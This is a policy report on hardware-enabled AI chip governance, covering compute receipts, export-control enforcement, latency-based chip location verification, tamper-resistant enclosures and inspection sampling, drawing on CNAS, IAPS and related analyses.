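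The signed records are called receipts, and an owner could combine them to prove that its chips have not done a particular computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a developer showing that it has not trained a model above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, the developer's chips performed 6 × 10^26 last year, and receipts show that 5.2 × 10^26 of those went to serving customers and running simulations. The remaining 8 × 10^25 are too few to reach the threshold. The developer has proved its claim without describing the remaining work, provided that the total covers all its chips and that it did not continue a run from the year before.

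Receipts could also cover deployed models, for instance by showing that a model had passed an evaluation or still had its safeguards. This goes well beyond what export controls require.

Putting everything in one processor makes the system easier to protect, but an attacker who defeats that processor defeats the whole system. All traffic to and from the chip also has to pass through that processor, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much this would slow the chip down.

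### Safety and export control in the CNAS papers

Verifying training runs is the part of the CNAS proposals most directly connected to AI safety, and the three main papers differ in how much they discuss it.

The January 2024 report begins with the dangers of capable AI in the hands of "irresponsible actors", including cyberattacks and new biological weapons. It calls the enforcement of export controls "one especially promising near-term application" and places international agreements on large-scale training among the "later applications". Verification is still one of the report's two main mechanisms, along with the operating license. CNAS hoped that verification would make possible agreements that governments could not otherwise trust.

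The December 2024 paper keeps both aims but leans further towards export control. It warns that new models acquire abilities "in ways that are difficult to predict", but the first two of the four benefits it lists are catching smugglers and making export restrictions more precise. The third combines reporting under the executive order with "future international agreements". The three mechanisms in its main table are location checks, limits on communication between chips, and licenses. Metering, which is needed to prove the size of a training run, appears only in the appendix.

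By June 2025, safety had almost disappeared from the proposals. All six recommendations in Grunewald and Fist's paper concern smuggling, and location verification is the only chip feature they include. The paper does include a description of CNAS's AI Safety & Stability Project, which is concerned with "anticipating and mitigating catastrophic AI failures".

The series' apparent retreat from safety may partly reflect changes in its authors and subjects. Grunewald and Fist were updating their 2023 paper, which was also about smuggling. The reporting rule that the other papers had used as an example no longer existed. Onni Aarne, the lead author of the January 2024 report, had taken up the international side in work for the flexHEG project.

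### Whether one feature can serve both aims

The best argument for combining the aims is that verification could make broad export controls less necessary. Shavit notes that the United States justified its October 2022 controls in part by the risk that China would use the chips to develop weapons or commit human rights abuses. If the two governments could agree on permitted uses and verify them, he argues, they might avoid or reverse some restrictions. He compares this to nuclear power, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and international inspections have allowed countries to have the fuel without the bomb material.

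O'Gara and colleagues make the argument more cautiously. They think a government might need extremely high confidence before lifting a control on an adversary, and would probably keep other defenses anyway. More realistically, verification could keep the controls from spreading to more countries.

Export control also gives governments and chipmakers a reason to pay for the hardware now. Agreements to limit AI could come later, perhaps at short notice, but new chips take years to design. CNAS says that once the features are in place, "they need not be used immediately". According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), whether such agreements are politically possible can depend on states' ability to verify them, so having the hardware ready could affect whether negotiations succeed.

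In export enforcement, the United States checks foreign owners without proving anything about its own AI projects. Under an agreement with China, however, American developers would have to prove their compliance to Chinese inspectors, using chips that an American company had designed and supplied with keys. If that company, or an agency with power over it, kept copies of the keys, it could sign false receipts for a secret American run.

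In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect existing commercial designs to fall short, because chipmakers hurry products to market and build them to resist weaker attackers. States might also suspect hidden flaws. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and think a similar flaw in a chip's physical defenses could be even harder to find. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, CSIS similarly warns that badly designed chip enforcement could erode foreign customers' trust in American technology.

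Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways around the problem. Countries could subject an open-source design to detailed international review, or design new components together and justify each choice to one another. If they cannot cooperate that closely, two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor, and every device would contain both. The device would lock if the processors' outputs disagreed, so neither bloc could use a back door in its own processor without the other's help. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the security from, say, 5 to 10 percent. They think existing firmware and processor designs could be adapted and checked afterwards, but the physical enclosure would probably need a new joint design.

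The methods would probably transfer from export control to an agreement between rival governments more easily than the chips would. Meters, signatures and tests of training transcripts work the same way whoever uses them, but if one side supplies a chip's keys and enclosure, the other has little reason to believe the chip's receipts. Spending on export enforcement could therefore bring an agreement closer by paying for research, but the governments would still have to build hardware they both trusted.

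### How far the technique has come

In an April 2026 review of twenty mechanisms, Ansari rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The mechanisms most useful for checking a treaty were the least mature. Ansari notes that CNAS expected development to take 18 months to four years, and the new chips to take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. On those figures, a useful system would be ready five and a half to eight years after leading chipmakers start work. Ansari warns that chip production may have spread to more countries by then, which would make a common design harder to require.

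Some less ambitious methods are available sooner. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and in what configuration. Software that analyzes power use, network traffic and similar signals has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those results come from cooperative settings, and researchers have not systematically tested whether the software still works when a customer tries to disguise the work, for instance by mixing in irrelevant calculations.

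Scher and Thiergart describe how re-running parts of a training run in a data center that both sides trust could check almost any property of the run, including the data and the model's design. This approach depends less on new chips but requires the developer to send the full training transcript to that data center. They rate Shavit's proposal to log weights on individual chips as moderately feasible within one to five years, and think it is worth trying on existing hardware.

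Proposals to slow or pause AI development depend more on proving what a chip has computed than existing law does. Ansari's review covers several of them, including the operation budgets that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed, which would be only as reliable as the meters that count the operations. Ansari concludes that these plans all depend on mechanisms that governments cannot yet rely on, including metering, proof of training compliance and private verification. Until they can, a government enforcing a pause would have to combine cloud records and inspections with cruder evidence such as electricity use. Large training runs and climate simulations both draw a lot of power for weeks, and no published study has measured how often a monitor would mistake one for the other.

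## Checking where a chip is

Proving where a chip is is simpler than proving what it has computed. CNAS favors a method from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an IAPS paper that Asher Brass and Onni Aarne published in May 2024. A trusted server at a known location, called a "landmark", sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

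### Timing a signed reply

The exchange is a remote attestation with a timer:

1. The landmark creates a fresh random number, records the time and sends the number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark records when the signature arrives and checks that it came from the right chip.
4. From the round-trip time, the landmark works out the farthest the chip could be.

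If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal, the distance *d* between the landmark and the chip obeys:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice. The limit holds even if the outward and return routes differ, since neither can be shorter than a straight line. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 100 km to the maximum distance at fiber speed, or 150 km at vacuum speed.

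Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in Malaysia, and the chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 12 milliseconds (ms):

Fiber: 200,000 × 0.012 ÷ 2 = 1,200 km

Vacuum: 300,000 × 0.012 ÷ 2 = 1,800 km

The island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is farther, so either speed rules out both places. The reply does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because the chip could also be in Sumatra or Ho Chi Minh City.

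A chip in Shenzhen cannot answer sooner than its distance from Singapore allows, because it cannot sign the random number before the number arrives. Waiting before it answers would only make it look farther away, so someone hiding a chip in China gains nothing by adding delay. An accomplice's computer in Malaysia could receive the number quickly, but without the chip's private key it would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. A slow reply is consistent with a chip being in China but does not prove that it is there.

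The chip's processing time also counts as travel time. If signing takes 5 ms, the circle's radius grows by 500 km at fiber speed. The landmark could subtract signing time, but only the minimum that signing is certain to take, however fast the chip works. Network congestion adds a delay that varies from moment to moment, so *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design document with the same title as the IAPS paper, has each landmark take about 20 measurements in a row and use the shortest.

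GPS can be accurate to about three meters, but it is easier to fool. A receiver calculates its position from satellite signals, so anyone who can fake those signals can change the position it reports. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and IAPS cites researchers who built a working attack for about $200. Another team steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the attack. The signals are also too weak to reach most chips inside a data center, and a receiver would need an antenna. Locating a chip by its internet address is no safer, because the owner can route its traffic through a computer in another country.

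### Detours and where to put the landmarks

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, traveling 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul. Such detours can make a chip in a permitted country seem like it might be in China.

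The location check can tolerate a longer detour in the signal's route if the landmark is close to the chip and far from China. The table shows three cases, using approximate straight-line distances and counting only the mainland and Hainan as China.

| Landmark | Chip | Landmark to chip | Landmark to China | Fastest possible reply by fiber | Slowest reply that rules out China, fiber speed | Slowest reply that rules out China, vacuum speed |
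|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 2,000 km | 3 ms | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Osaka | Tokyo | 400 km | 960 km | 4 ms | 9.6 ms | 6.4 ms |
| Darwin | Jakarta | 2,700 km | 4,100 km | 27 ms | 41 ms | 27 ms |

IAPS tested the Osaka case with real measurements between data centers. A message took an average of 4.665 ms one way between Tokyo and Osaka, or 9.33 ms for the round trip. At fiber speed, that puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, a radius that ends just short of China's northeastern corner. If the Japanese buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the round trip would have taken about 48 ms and the radius would have been 4,848 km, so the chip would have failed the test.

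At vacuum speed, the honest chip in Tokyo would also have failed, because its circle would have had a radius of 1,400 km, enough to reach Shanghai. IAPS tried vacuum speed on other real measurements and estimated that honest chips might fail more than half the time. The simplest remedy is a closer landmark. The example deliberately assumed there was none in Tokyo, but a landmark there that received a reply in 2 ms would place the chip within 300 km, even at vacuum speed.

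Landmarks need to be densest near restricted countries. Gdansk, Poland, is only about 100 km from Kaliningrad, Russia, so a landmark in Gdansk would have to receive a chip's reply in less than 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad. The design document singles out Taiwan and South Korea as needing especially dense coverage. IAPS thinks several landmarks each would be enough for the Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, for a worldwide total of several dozen at most.

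Those few dozen servers could be ordinary rented ones. IAPS tentatively estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so 40 would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later, much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

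Another way to account for detours is to assume that the signal traveled more slowly. In the design document, landmarks first measure how long messages take to travel between them, then use the results to convert delay into distance, with a curve that covers about 95 percent of the measurements. This makes the circles smaller, but a smuggler could exploit the conversion because it assumes that the chip uses the ordinary internet.

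Suppose measurements between landmarks in a region suggest that each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 60 km, instead of the 100 km that fiber allows. A smuggler then connects a chip to a landmark 1,000 km away by a straight private cable, and the chip responds in 10 ms. Using the 60 km figure would wrongly place the chip within 600 km of the landmark, whereas using the physical limit for fiber would correctly place it within 1,000 km.

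IAPS estimates that leasing a private fiber strand between Kaliningrad and Gdansk might cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a government or large company could easily afford. A smuggler would need a faster medium, such as a radio or satellite laser link, to beat the physical limit for fiber, and switching the signal between media could use up the time saved. It therefore seems safer to use that limit wherever landmarks are close enough, and to treat a pass that depends on the calibrated curve as weaker evidence.

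An attacker could also take over a landmark and have it report false times. IAPS cites work in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 km. The danger is greater if a single quick reply is enough to clear a chip, since one corrupt landmark could then clear any number of chips. It would help to require passes from two landmarks under separate control and to keep landmarks out of China, where the authorities could get physical access to them.

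### What CNAS recommends

CNAS's December 2024 paper says policymakers could pursue country-level location checks immediately, while more demanding mechanisms go through further research. It gives the example of a server in Australia that times replies from chips sold to Indonesia. In the table's Darwin row, which fits this example, a reply from Jakarta has 14 ms to spare at fiber speed, but at vacuum speed it passes only if the cable is almost perfectly straight.

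Under the paper's proposal, BIS would continue to presume approval of applications to export chips to Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates if the chips had secure location verification, and would presume denial if they did not. The location checks would also show which countries and companies were losing chips, so BIS could restrict only those buyers.

By June 2025, Grunewald and Fist had a more detailed plan. Chip designers would add the feature through a firmware update and set up landmarks outside China. They would ask each buyer to verify the location of its chips within a month of shipping, in place of a manual inspection, and regularly after that. The designer would keep a running list of chips and buyers, and would investigate and tell BIS whenever a sizable batch went missing.

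Grunewald and Fist stress that owners would decide whether and when to prove where their chips are, and that the designer would receive no other data. They also suggest BIS could require periodic proof as a condition of importing the chips, which would leave an owner abroad with little choice. Congress has considered the Chip Security Act, which would make such checks mandatory.

The location check requires much less of the hardware than an operating license does. A licensed chip needs a tamper-resistant clock or meter and a lock on its operation. In a location check, the landmark does the timing, and the chip only has to protect a key and sign with it. IAPS says the security modules in Nvidia and AMD chips could probably do this after a firmware update.

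Disabling the location software also achieves less than disabling a license check, which lets the chip run freely. Without the location software, the owner can no longer show that the chip is outside China, so to benefit from tampering, he has to produce a convincing false reply.

This design is simple, but a failed check doesn't stop the chip. CNAS also describes a stricter version in which the chip measures the delay itself and slows down if it cannot show that it is outside a restricted region. The chip would then need a trustworthy clock and a lock after all, which CNAS says would take much stronger hardware security.

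### Tests on real chips

Most evidence of accuracy comes from ordinary computers on the internet. The design document cites a 2022 study by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz that located machines in Europe with a median error below 100 km, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 computers. Peiyao Sheng and colleagues got similar precision in the United States in 2024 with 450 landmarks. Europe and the United States have dense, well-connected networks, so these results may be better than a regulator could expect in Southeast Asia. The median error also doesn't show how large the worst errors are, and the worst errors would set off false alarms.

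For AI chips, Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s. It used the H100's existing ability to prove its identity and ran the landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, so the testers did not have to build their own network. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) also cites H100 demonstrations to argue for a legal requirement. Neither article gives a measured error or the share of correctly declared chips that passed.

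Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own version by late 2025. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, customers could choose to install it as a software update. The software uses the chips' confidential-computing features and estimates location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was exploring support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the delays made it possible to estimate which country a chip was in. Export control requires about that level of precision, but the claim is a description of the product, not a test result.

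The demonstrations are good evidence that existing chips can respond to a landmark server without new hardware. Investigators' workload depends on how often a chip in a Malaysian or Vietnamese data center would fail the location check despite being where it should be, and that rate is still unknown.

### Chips that do not answer

A location check works only on a chip that is switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. An air-gapped data center can receive an operating license on a storage device, but its chips can't complete a location check, which requires a timed exchange with an outside server.

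A first check soon after delivery would limit how long a buyer could claim that chips were still in storage, but later checks matter more. The 2,400 H100s that went to China through Malaysia could have passed a check in the Malaysian data center and left the next day. With monthly checks, the exporter would have noticed within about a month that the chips had stopped responding.

By then the chips would be running in China, and the shell company might no longer exist. But the exporter could stop selling through the distributor involved, and BIS would have a lead that was a month old instead of several years old. A smuggler who plans to use each shell company only once might accept these consequences, but a distributor with a business to protect would find it harder to keep supplying him.

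A chip may also fail to respond because it has broken down, its owner has retired it, or a firewall blocks unfamiliar messages by default. Suppose that 100,000 chips are registered abroad and 1,000 of them are secretly in China. If all of the smuggled chips fail a check and 5 percent of the others fail by mistake, investigators will have 5,950 failures to explain, and only about one in six will be a smuggled chip. If repeated checks cut the mistakes to 0.5 percent, there will be 1,495 failures, and about two in three will be smuggled chips.

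The design document proposes repeating measurements over hours or days before anyone flags a chip. It would also have owners report resales and retirements. Repetition helps with temporary faults, but a chip whose traffic always takes a long detour will fail every time until someone installs a closer landmark. Patterns across many chips can also help. A few scattered failures in a large data center look like normal wear, but a visit would be justified if 2,400 chips from one buyer stopped responding in the same week.

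In a 2026 analysis, CSET researchers Kyle Miller and Jacob Feldgoise compared the costs and benefits of such visits with those of timed checks. An accompanying CSET report had found these to be the two best ways to verify a chip's location. Miller and Feldgoise concluded that timed checks were more cost-effective, and that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of physical inspections. BIS has too few officers in Asia to inspect every site, but it could use timed checks to choose a few to visit.

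Physical inspections and landmark checks each cover a weakness in the other. Inspectors can enter an air-gapped building or open a crate in a warehouse, where a chip can't respond to a landmark. But US prosecutors allege, according to Exame, that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. A replica has no private key with which to sign a landmark's message, so an inspector can identify one on the spot by connecting it and requesting a signature. Remote video tours are cheaper than visits, but IAPS warns that an owner could stage them or use AI to generate the footage.

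### One key, two places

The timed reply shows where the private key is, and investigators infer that the chip is in the same place. A smuggler who extracts the key could load it onto a small computer in Malaysia and send the chip to China. The computer would answer the Singapore landmark in 12 ms with a valid signature. More landmarks or more frequent checks would not reveal this, because the device holding the key would be in Malaysia.

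The software that relays the messages also creates some risk. According to the design document, most AI accelerators cannot run the verification themselves, so a CPU in the same server handles the connection and passes on what the accelerator signs. If the CPU could read the key or generate signatures, the owner could sign messages away from the accelerator without attacking it.

One reply is that each chip has its own key. The Malaysian broker would have had to extract 2,400 keys and keep answering the checks with each one for as long as they continued. The cost would depend on how well the chip protects its key against physical attack. If an attacker needs days of laboratory work for each chip, smuggling a handful might still be profitable, but smuggling thousands would be difficult. If he finds a software flaw that exposes the keys, he can repeat the attack on every chip at little expense.

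In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. They recognized individual GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. A regulator would need the method to work across hundreds of thousands of chips as they age. The method would also have to resist imitation, since a computer that could reproduce a chip's fingerprint would be as useful to a smuggler as a copied key.

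### Chips rented to users abroad

A Chinese company can also leave the chips in Malaysia and rent them over the internet. The chips would report their true location and pass every check while training a model for a customer who could not legally buy them. The design document excludes this case from its scope, along with chips that China makes itself.

A customer who rents chips from a cloud provider doesn't have to smuggle them, but the provider can cut off access, and the chips remain in a country where inspectors may be able to reach them. If location checks make smuggling riskier, some buyers will probably rent instead, so a fall in the number of missing chips would overstate how much computing power the controls had kept from China.

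The way to address chip rental is to control who the customers are. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* describes new Commerce Department rules that require a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center serving countries barred from buying them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia plans to implement the department's revised rules on cloud access and supports legislation to formally authorize them.

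Location checks can help enforce such rules by confirming which data center holds the chips, so officials know which provider's customer records to examine. But those records may list only a newly registered company in Singapore, and a shell company can rent computing power as easily as it can buy a server. A meter on the chip could show that this customer was running an unusually large training job, but the provider would still have to find out who was behind the account.

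## Making the chips resist tampering

All of CNAS's mechanisms require a chip to protect something from its own owner. A location check needs a private key that stays in the chip, and an operating license needs a lock that the owner cannot remove. How strong the protection must be depends on who the owner is. CNAS's January 2024 report considers three settings, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. As in computer security, an "adversary" is anyone trying to get around a mechanism, whether an American company avoiding a reporting rule or a foreign army.

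### Three settings

In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner might break a rule if it were easy but won't attack the hardware. An example is an American cloud company that would rather not report a large training run. It has the machines in its own building and controls most of the software on them, but it could lose contracts if it broke the rule, and its engineers might reveal the violation. The security features on current chips, with suitable firmware, should be enough for an owner like this.

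In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner will tamper with the chips if he expects to get away with it. He might, for example, run a data center in the Gulf and want to buy next year's chips too. He has the hardware to himself for months at a time but has to let inspectors in occasionally. CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips could be enough in this setting, because tampering leaves lasting evidence that inspectors could find at their next visit.

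In an openly adversarial setting, the chips' owner doesn't care who finds out about tampering. The 2,400 H100s that went to China through Malaysia ended up with such an owner. No American inspector will visit, and he can open and ruin as many chips as he can afford. Evidence of tampering is useless if nobody will look at it, so the hardware has to prevent tampering, which is called being tamper-proof.

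Ansari instead sorts attackers by resources, into commercial companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states. The difference affects how much protection to build. A state that has signed an agreement and admits inspectors is extremely well equipped, but it belongs in CNAS's covert setting because it has a lot to lose. A small reseller in Shenzhen with a crate of smuggled GPUs is an open adversary but has hardly any equipment, so protection that a state laboratory could defeat might still stop it.

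### Enclosure, sensor and key

A tamper-resistant chip combines an enclosure, sensors and a protected key. The enclosure is a housing around the chip or board that an attacker has to get through to reach anything valuable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says there are many low-cost ways to undermine security and monitoring features that lack this kind of protection. But an enclosure alone only delays an attacker, who could replace it given enough time and a spare.

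One sensor design detects a breach using a fine mesh of electrodes that lines the enclosure. A circuit underneath checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits. It also measures the mesh's electrical properties, which differ slightly from one enclosure to the next, so an attacker cannot avoid detection simply by fitting a new cover.

If a sensor detects an intrusion, the chip erases its private key and can no longer sign a location check or a report of its computation. Ansari explains that in the FlexHEG designs, the chip can also blow microscopic fuses to disable itself permanently. Erasing the key would not stop a smuggler who only wants to run the chip, unless the chip also needs the key to operate.

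The usual tamper sensors need a battery to detect tampering while the chip is unplugged, such as during shipping. The mesh design doesn't need one because the chip never stores the key. Each time the chip powers on, it measures the mesh and computes the key from the result. If someone has drilled through the mesh, the measurements change, so the chip computes the wrong key and can't unlock what the right key protects.

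The same parts can make a chip tamper-evident or tamper-proof. A tamper-evident chip only has to keep a mark or record of tampering that the owner cannot remove before the inspector arrives, while a tamper-proof chip has to respond immediately, with nobody there to judge whether the alarm is real. An overheated server or a rough delivery could therefore set off a false alarm that destroys an honest customer's chip. The enclosure must also let out the heat of a processor that runs at full power for months, which makes the chip much harder to protect than a payment card.

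AI accelerators are still better suited to such protection than most chips. According to CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, the processors and memory chips that could in principle support on-chip security features make up only about 20 to 30 percent of the semiconductor market. Much of the rest, including sensors and power components, lacks the necessary computing power and memory, but accelerators have plenty of both. The H100s in the Malaysian case were worth about $50,000 each, so even a fairly expensive enclosure would add only a small fraction to the price.

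### From firmware to tamper-proof hardware

CNAS proposes introducing the protections in stages, so that chips become useful for enforcement before they are fully secure. The interim operating license, delivered as a firmware update, would come first. Next would come tamper-evident hardware, which CNAS calls "relatively feasible", with occasional inspections. The goal for later generations of chips would be full tamper-proofing, which would make inspections less necessary.

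The first stage seems poorly suited to its purpose, because firmware protects only against owners who won't attack the hardware, and CNAS would use it where the risk of diversion is high. Using it there makes sense only as an extra precaution for exports that the government already plans to allow. If BIS approved a new sale because the chips had a firmware lock, it would be relying on the weakest form of protection against the most capable attackers.

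CNAS wants the Commerce Department to match export licenses to the security features of each device. The department would base the required features on the attackers it expects in each place, with help from the intelligence agencies. A tamper-evident chip might qualify for a data center in Vietnam that admits inspectors. Exports of controlled chips to China would have to wait for much more testing.

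CNAS proposes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run red-teaming programs, in which experts attack a product to find its weaknesses, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report. It suggests starting with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the hardware security of today's AI chips. Outside laboratories could meanwhile develop tamper-proof enclosures, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology could publish standards and reference designs.

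A prize for breaking the chips' protections is cheap and could begin without any new hardware. A quick win would be informative, but the lack of a winner would prove much less, because the people most able to break the chips might work for a government that prefers to keep its methods secret. A smuggler with a $120 million order also has more to gain from exploiting a flaw than most prizes would pay. Timing matters too, because a manufacturer can correct a flaw in the circuitry before production but cannot recall chips that are already in Shenzhen.

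### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors cannot open every server in a large data center, but a random sample will find widespread tampering. If the owner has altered a share *p* of the chips and the inspectors examine *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the owner has altered 1 percent of the chips, a sample of 300 gives:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

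The size of the fleet hardly matters. Three hundred chips are as good a sample of a million as of 100,000, as long as the altered share is the same. The share matters a great deal, as the figures for a fleet of 100,000 show:

| Altered chips | Share of the fleet | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | almost certain | 29 |
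| 1,000 | 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 3% | about 26,000 |

Inspecting a sample of chips works well when the owner has to alter many of them, for instance to hide how much computation a large training run used. It is likely to miss a handful of tampered chips, which could be enough to pass gradients between two supposedly separate clusters. Inspectors looking for that would do better to examine the network connections.

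The calculation assumes that inspectors can enter the site and reach any chip they choose. They also need a complete list of the chips, which should come from the exporter's records. If they chose only from the chips in the racks, they would never notice the ones that had gone to China. With the exporter's list, they can record any chip the owner cannot produce as missing.

The owner must not have time to swap or repair chips after learning which ones will be inspected, and the inspectors must be able to recognize an altered chip. If they miss half of the altered chips they examine, the chance of catching the owner falls from 95 to 78 percent, and they need a sample of about 600 chips to bring it back to 95 percent.

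Inspectors could also save time by opening fewer servers, but they would be more likely to miss tampering. Three hundred chips chosen at random from a large data center would be in almost 300 different servers. If each server holds eight chips, inspectors could examine about the same number of chips by opening only 38 servers. But an owner who tampers with a server would probably alter all eight chips. If the owner has done this to 1 percent of the servers, a sample of 38 has only a 32 percent chance of including a tampered server.

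The chance of detection needed to deter tampering depends on the penalty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post about verifying AI agreements between rival governments, uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that an attacker who wants to remain hidden will not cheat if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. The penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95 percent, but about 34 times as large if it is 3 percent.

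A cloud company that expects to buy chips for the next ten years could lose far more from a ban than it would gain by tampering. A shell company has nothing to lose once it no longer has the chips, so inspections would not deter it even if they were certain to detect tampering. Tamper-evidence therefore depends on BIS allowing sales only to buyers that a ban would hurt, a kind of judgment exporters have struggled to make.

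### Eighteen months to four years

CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security. This estimate is hard to check against experience because nobody has built this kind of protection into a leading AI chip.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a forecasting essay that starts its timelines in early 2026, still calls this the best expert forecast it found, but notes that the CNAS report gives no cost estimates and appears to assume that chip companies would lead the work. So far, those companies have not led efforts on tamper-evidence or tamper-proofing.

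It is also somewhat unclear what the estimate of 18 months to four years covers. CNAS's summary mentions both tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing alongside it, but according to the essay, the full report's timing table gives roughly one to four years for tamper-evidence and four to eight for complete tamper-proofing. If the essay is right about the table, the shorter and better-known estimate applies to chips that inspectors can visit, and protecting smuggled chips from a state would take about twice as long.

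If leading firms had begun in January 2024, they would now be 33 months into the work, between the optimistic end of the estimate (July 2025) and the pessimistic end (January 2028). But the estimate counts only time spent on technical work. In December 2024, CNAS was still calling for faster research on hardware security.

Some smaller groups have started this work. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from two nonprofit funders in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. By the time of the forecasting essay, no flexHEG projects were active, but two startups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, were still working on physical protection. Customers can add Tamper Sec's components to servers they already own, which would help with existing chips but protects them less well than a design built in from the start.

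The further four years in Ansari's timeline allow for new chips to replace old ones. If leading firms started in October 2026, they would finish between April 2028 and October 2030, and wide deployment would follow between 2032 and 2034. A firm that doesn't have a security feature ready for one chip design might also have to wait for the next. Nvidia introduces a new data center architecture every one to two years.

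The forecasting essay assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 65 percent a year. If every chip made after a given date had the protection and nobody retired older chips, unprotected chips would provide 61 percent of the total computing power after one year, 37 percent after two and 13 percent after four.

That decline is reassuring for a regulator who wants most computation to be verifiable, but less so for one who wants to prevent a secret training run, because the number of unprotected chips has not fallen. Ten thousand of them could still complete the 290-day run described earlier. They would eventually break down or become too expensive to run, but a government that badly wanted the result might accept the electricity costs.

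### Evidence since 2024

RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which Ansari quotes, was more cautious than CNAS about existing chips. It found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". They are meant to protect cloud customers who share a machine and have no physical access to it. RAND concluded that more research was needed before the mechanisms could remain secure in an adversary's possession.

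The record of trusted execution environments (TEEs) supports RAND's caution. Bellemare (2024) writes in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* that current TEEs are not secure against physical attacks. Researchers have repeatedly defeated the protections of commercial TEEs, including Intel's widely used SGX. Many of these products are not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, so the failures are weak evidence of what a company could achieve if it tried. But they do show that CNAS's argument from existing features is much stronger for firmware checks and signatures than for physical security.

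Ansari's 2026 review reaches a similar conclusion two years later. It rates physical inspections as deployable now and software location checks as near-term. Off-switches, remote disablement, and attestation that could withstand attack by a state still require research and development. These ratings roughly match the order of CNAS's stages, but they suggest there had been little progress on the later ones.

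Ansari also doubts that the security blocks can be as small as Petrie hopes. Payment cards need extra circuitry to resist attackers who have the card in their hands, and Petrie allows only 40,000 transistors per block, which leaves little room for it. This objection seems manageable, because even if each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would use only 2.5 percent of an H100's transistors. A more serious problem is that the blocks would be spread across the chip with no single enclosure around them, so each would need its own protection.

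The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more hopeful. In its 2025 report on international verification, it considers it possible to verify AI in data centers within a few years, given serious efforts. The report covers enclosures of several sizes and mechanisms both on and off the chip. An enclosure around a server or a room would not have to wait for the next generation of chips. It would suit an operator who cooperates with inspectors, but a smuggler could remove the chips from it.

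### A state with the chips in hand

Critics of on-chip governance have a good case that a determined state will eventually defeat a chip's protections. Designers have to anticipate every attack before production because they cannot change the hardware afterwards. The attacker can take years, use methods that did not exist when the chip was designed, and destroy hundreds of chips for practice. Rohlf's point about firmware also applies here, because a state that finds one shared flaw has probably broken every chip with that design. AI tools may make such flaws easier to find, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* starts by assuming that states will use AI in their attacks.

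Ansari replies that physical attacks do not scale. A state laboratory may be able to defeat the protections of a single chip, but doing the same to thousands one at a time is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". If each chip took two days in a specialized laboratory, the 2,400 smuggled H100s would occupy one laboratory for 13 years. The 140,000 chips in CNAS's median estimate for 2024 would occupy 100 laboratories for more than seven years, and either is long enough for chips to lose much of their value.

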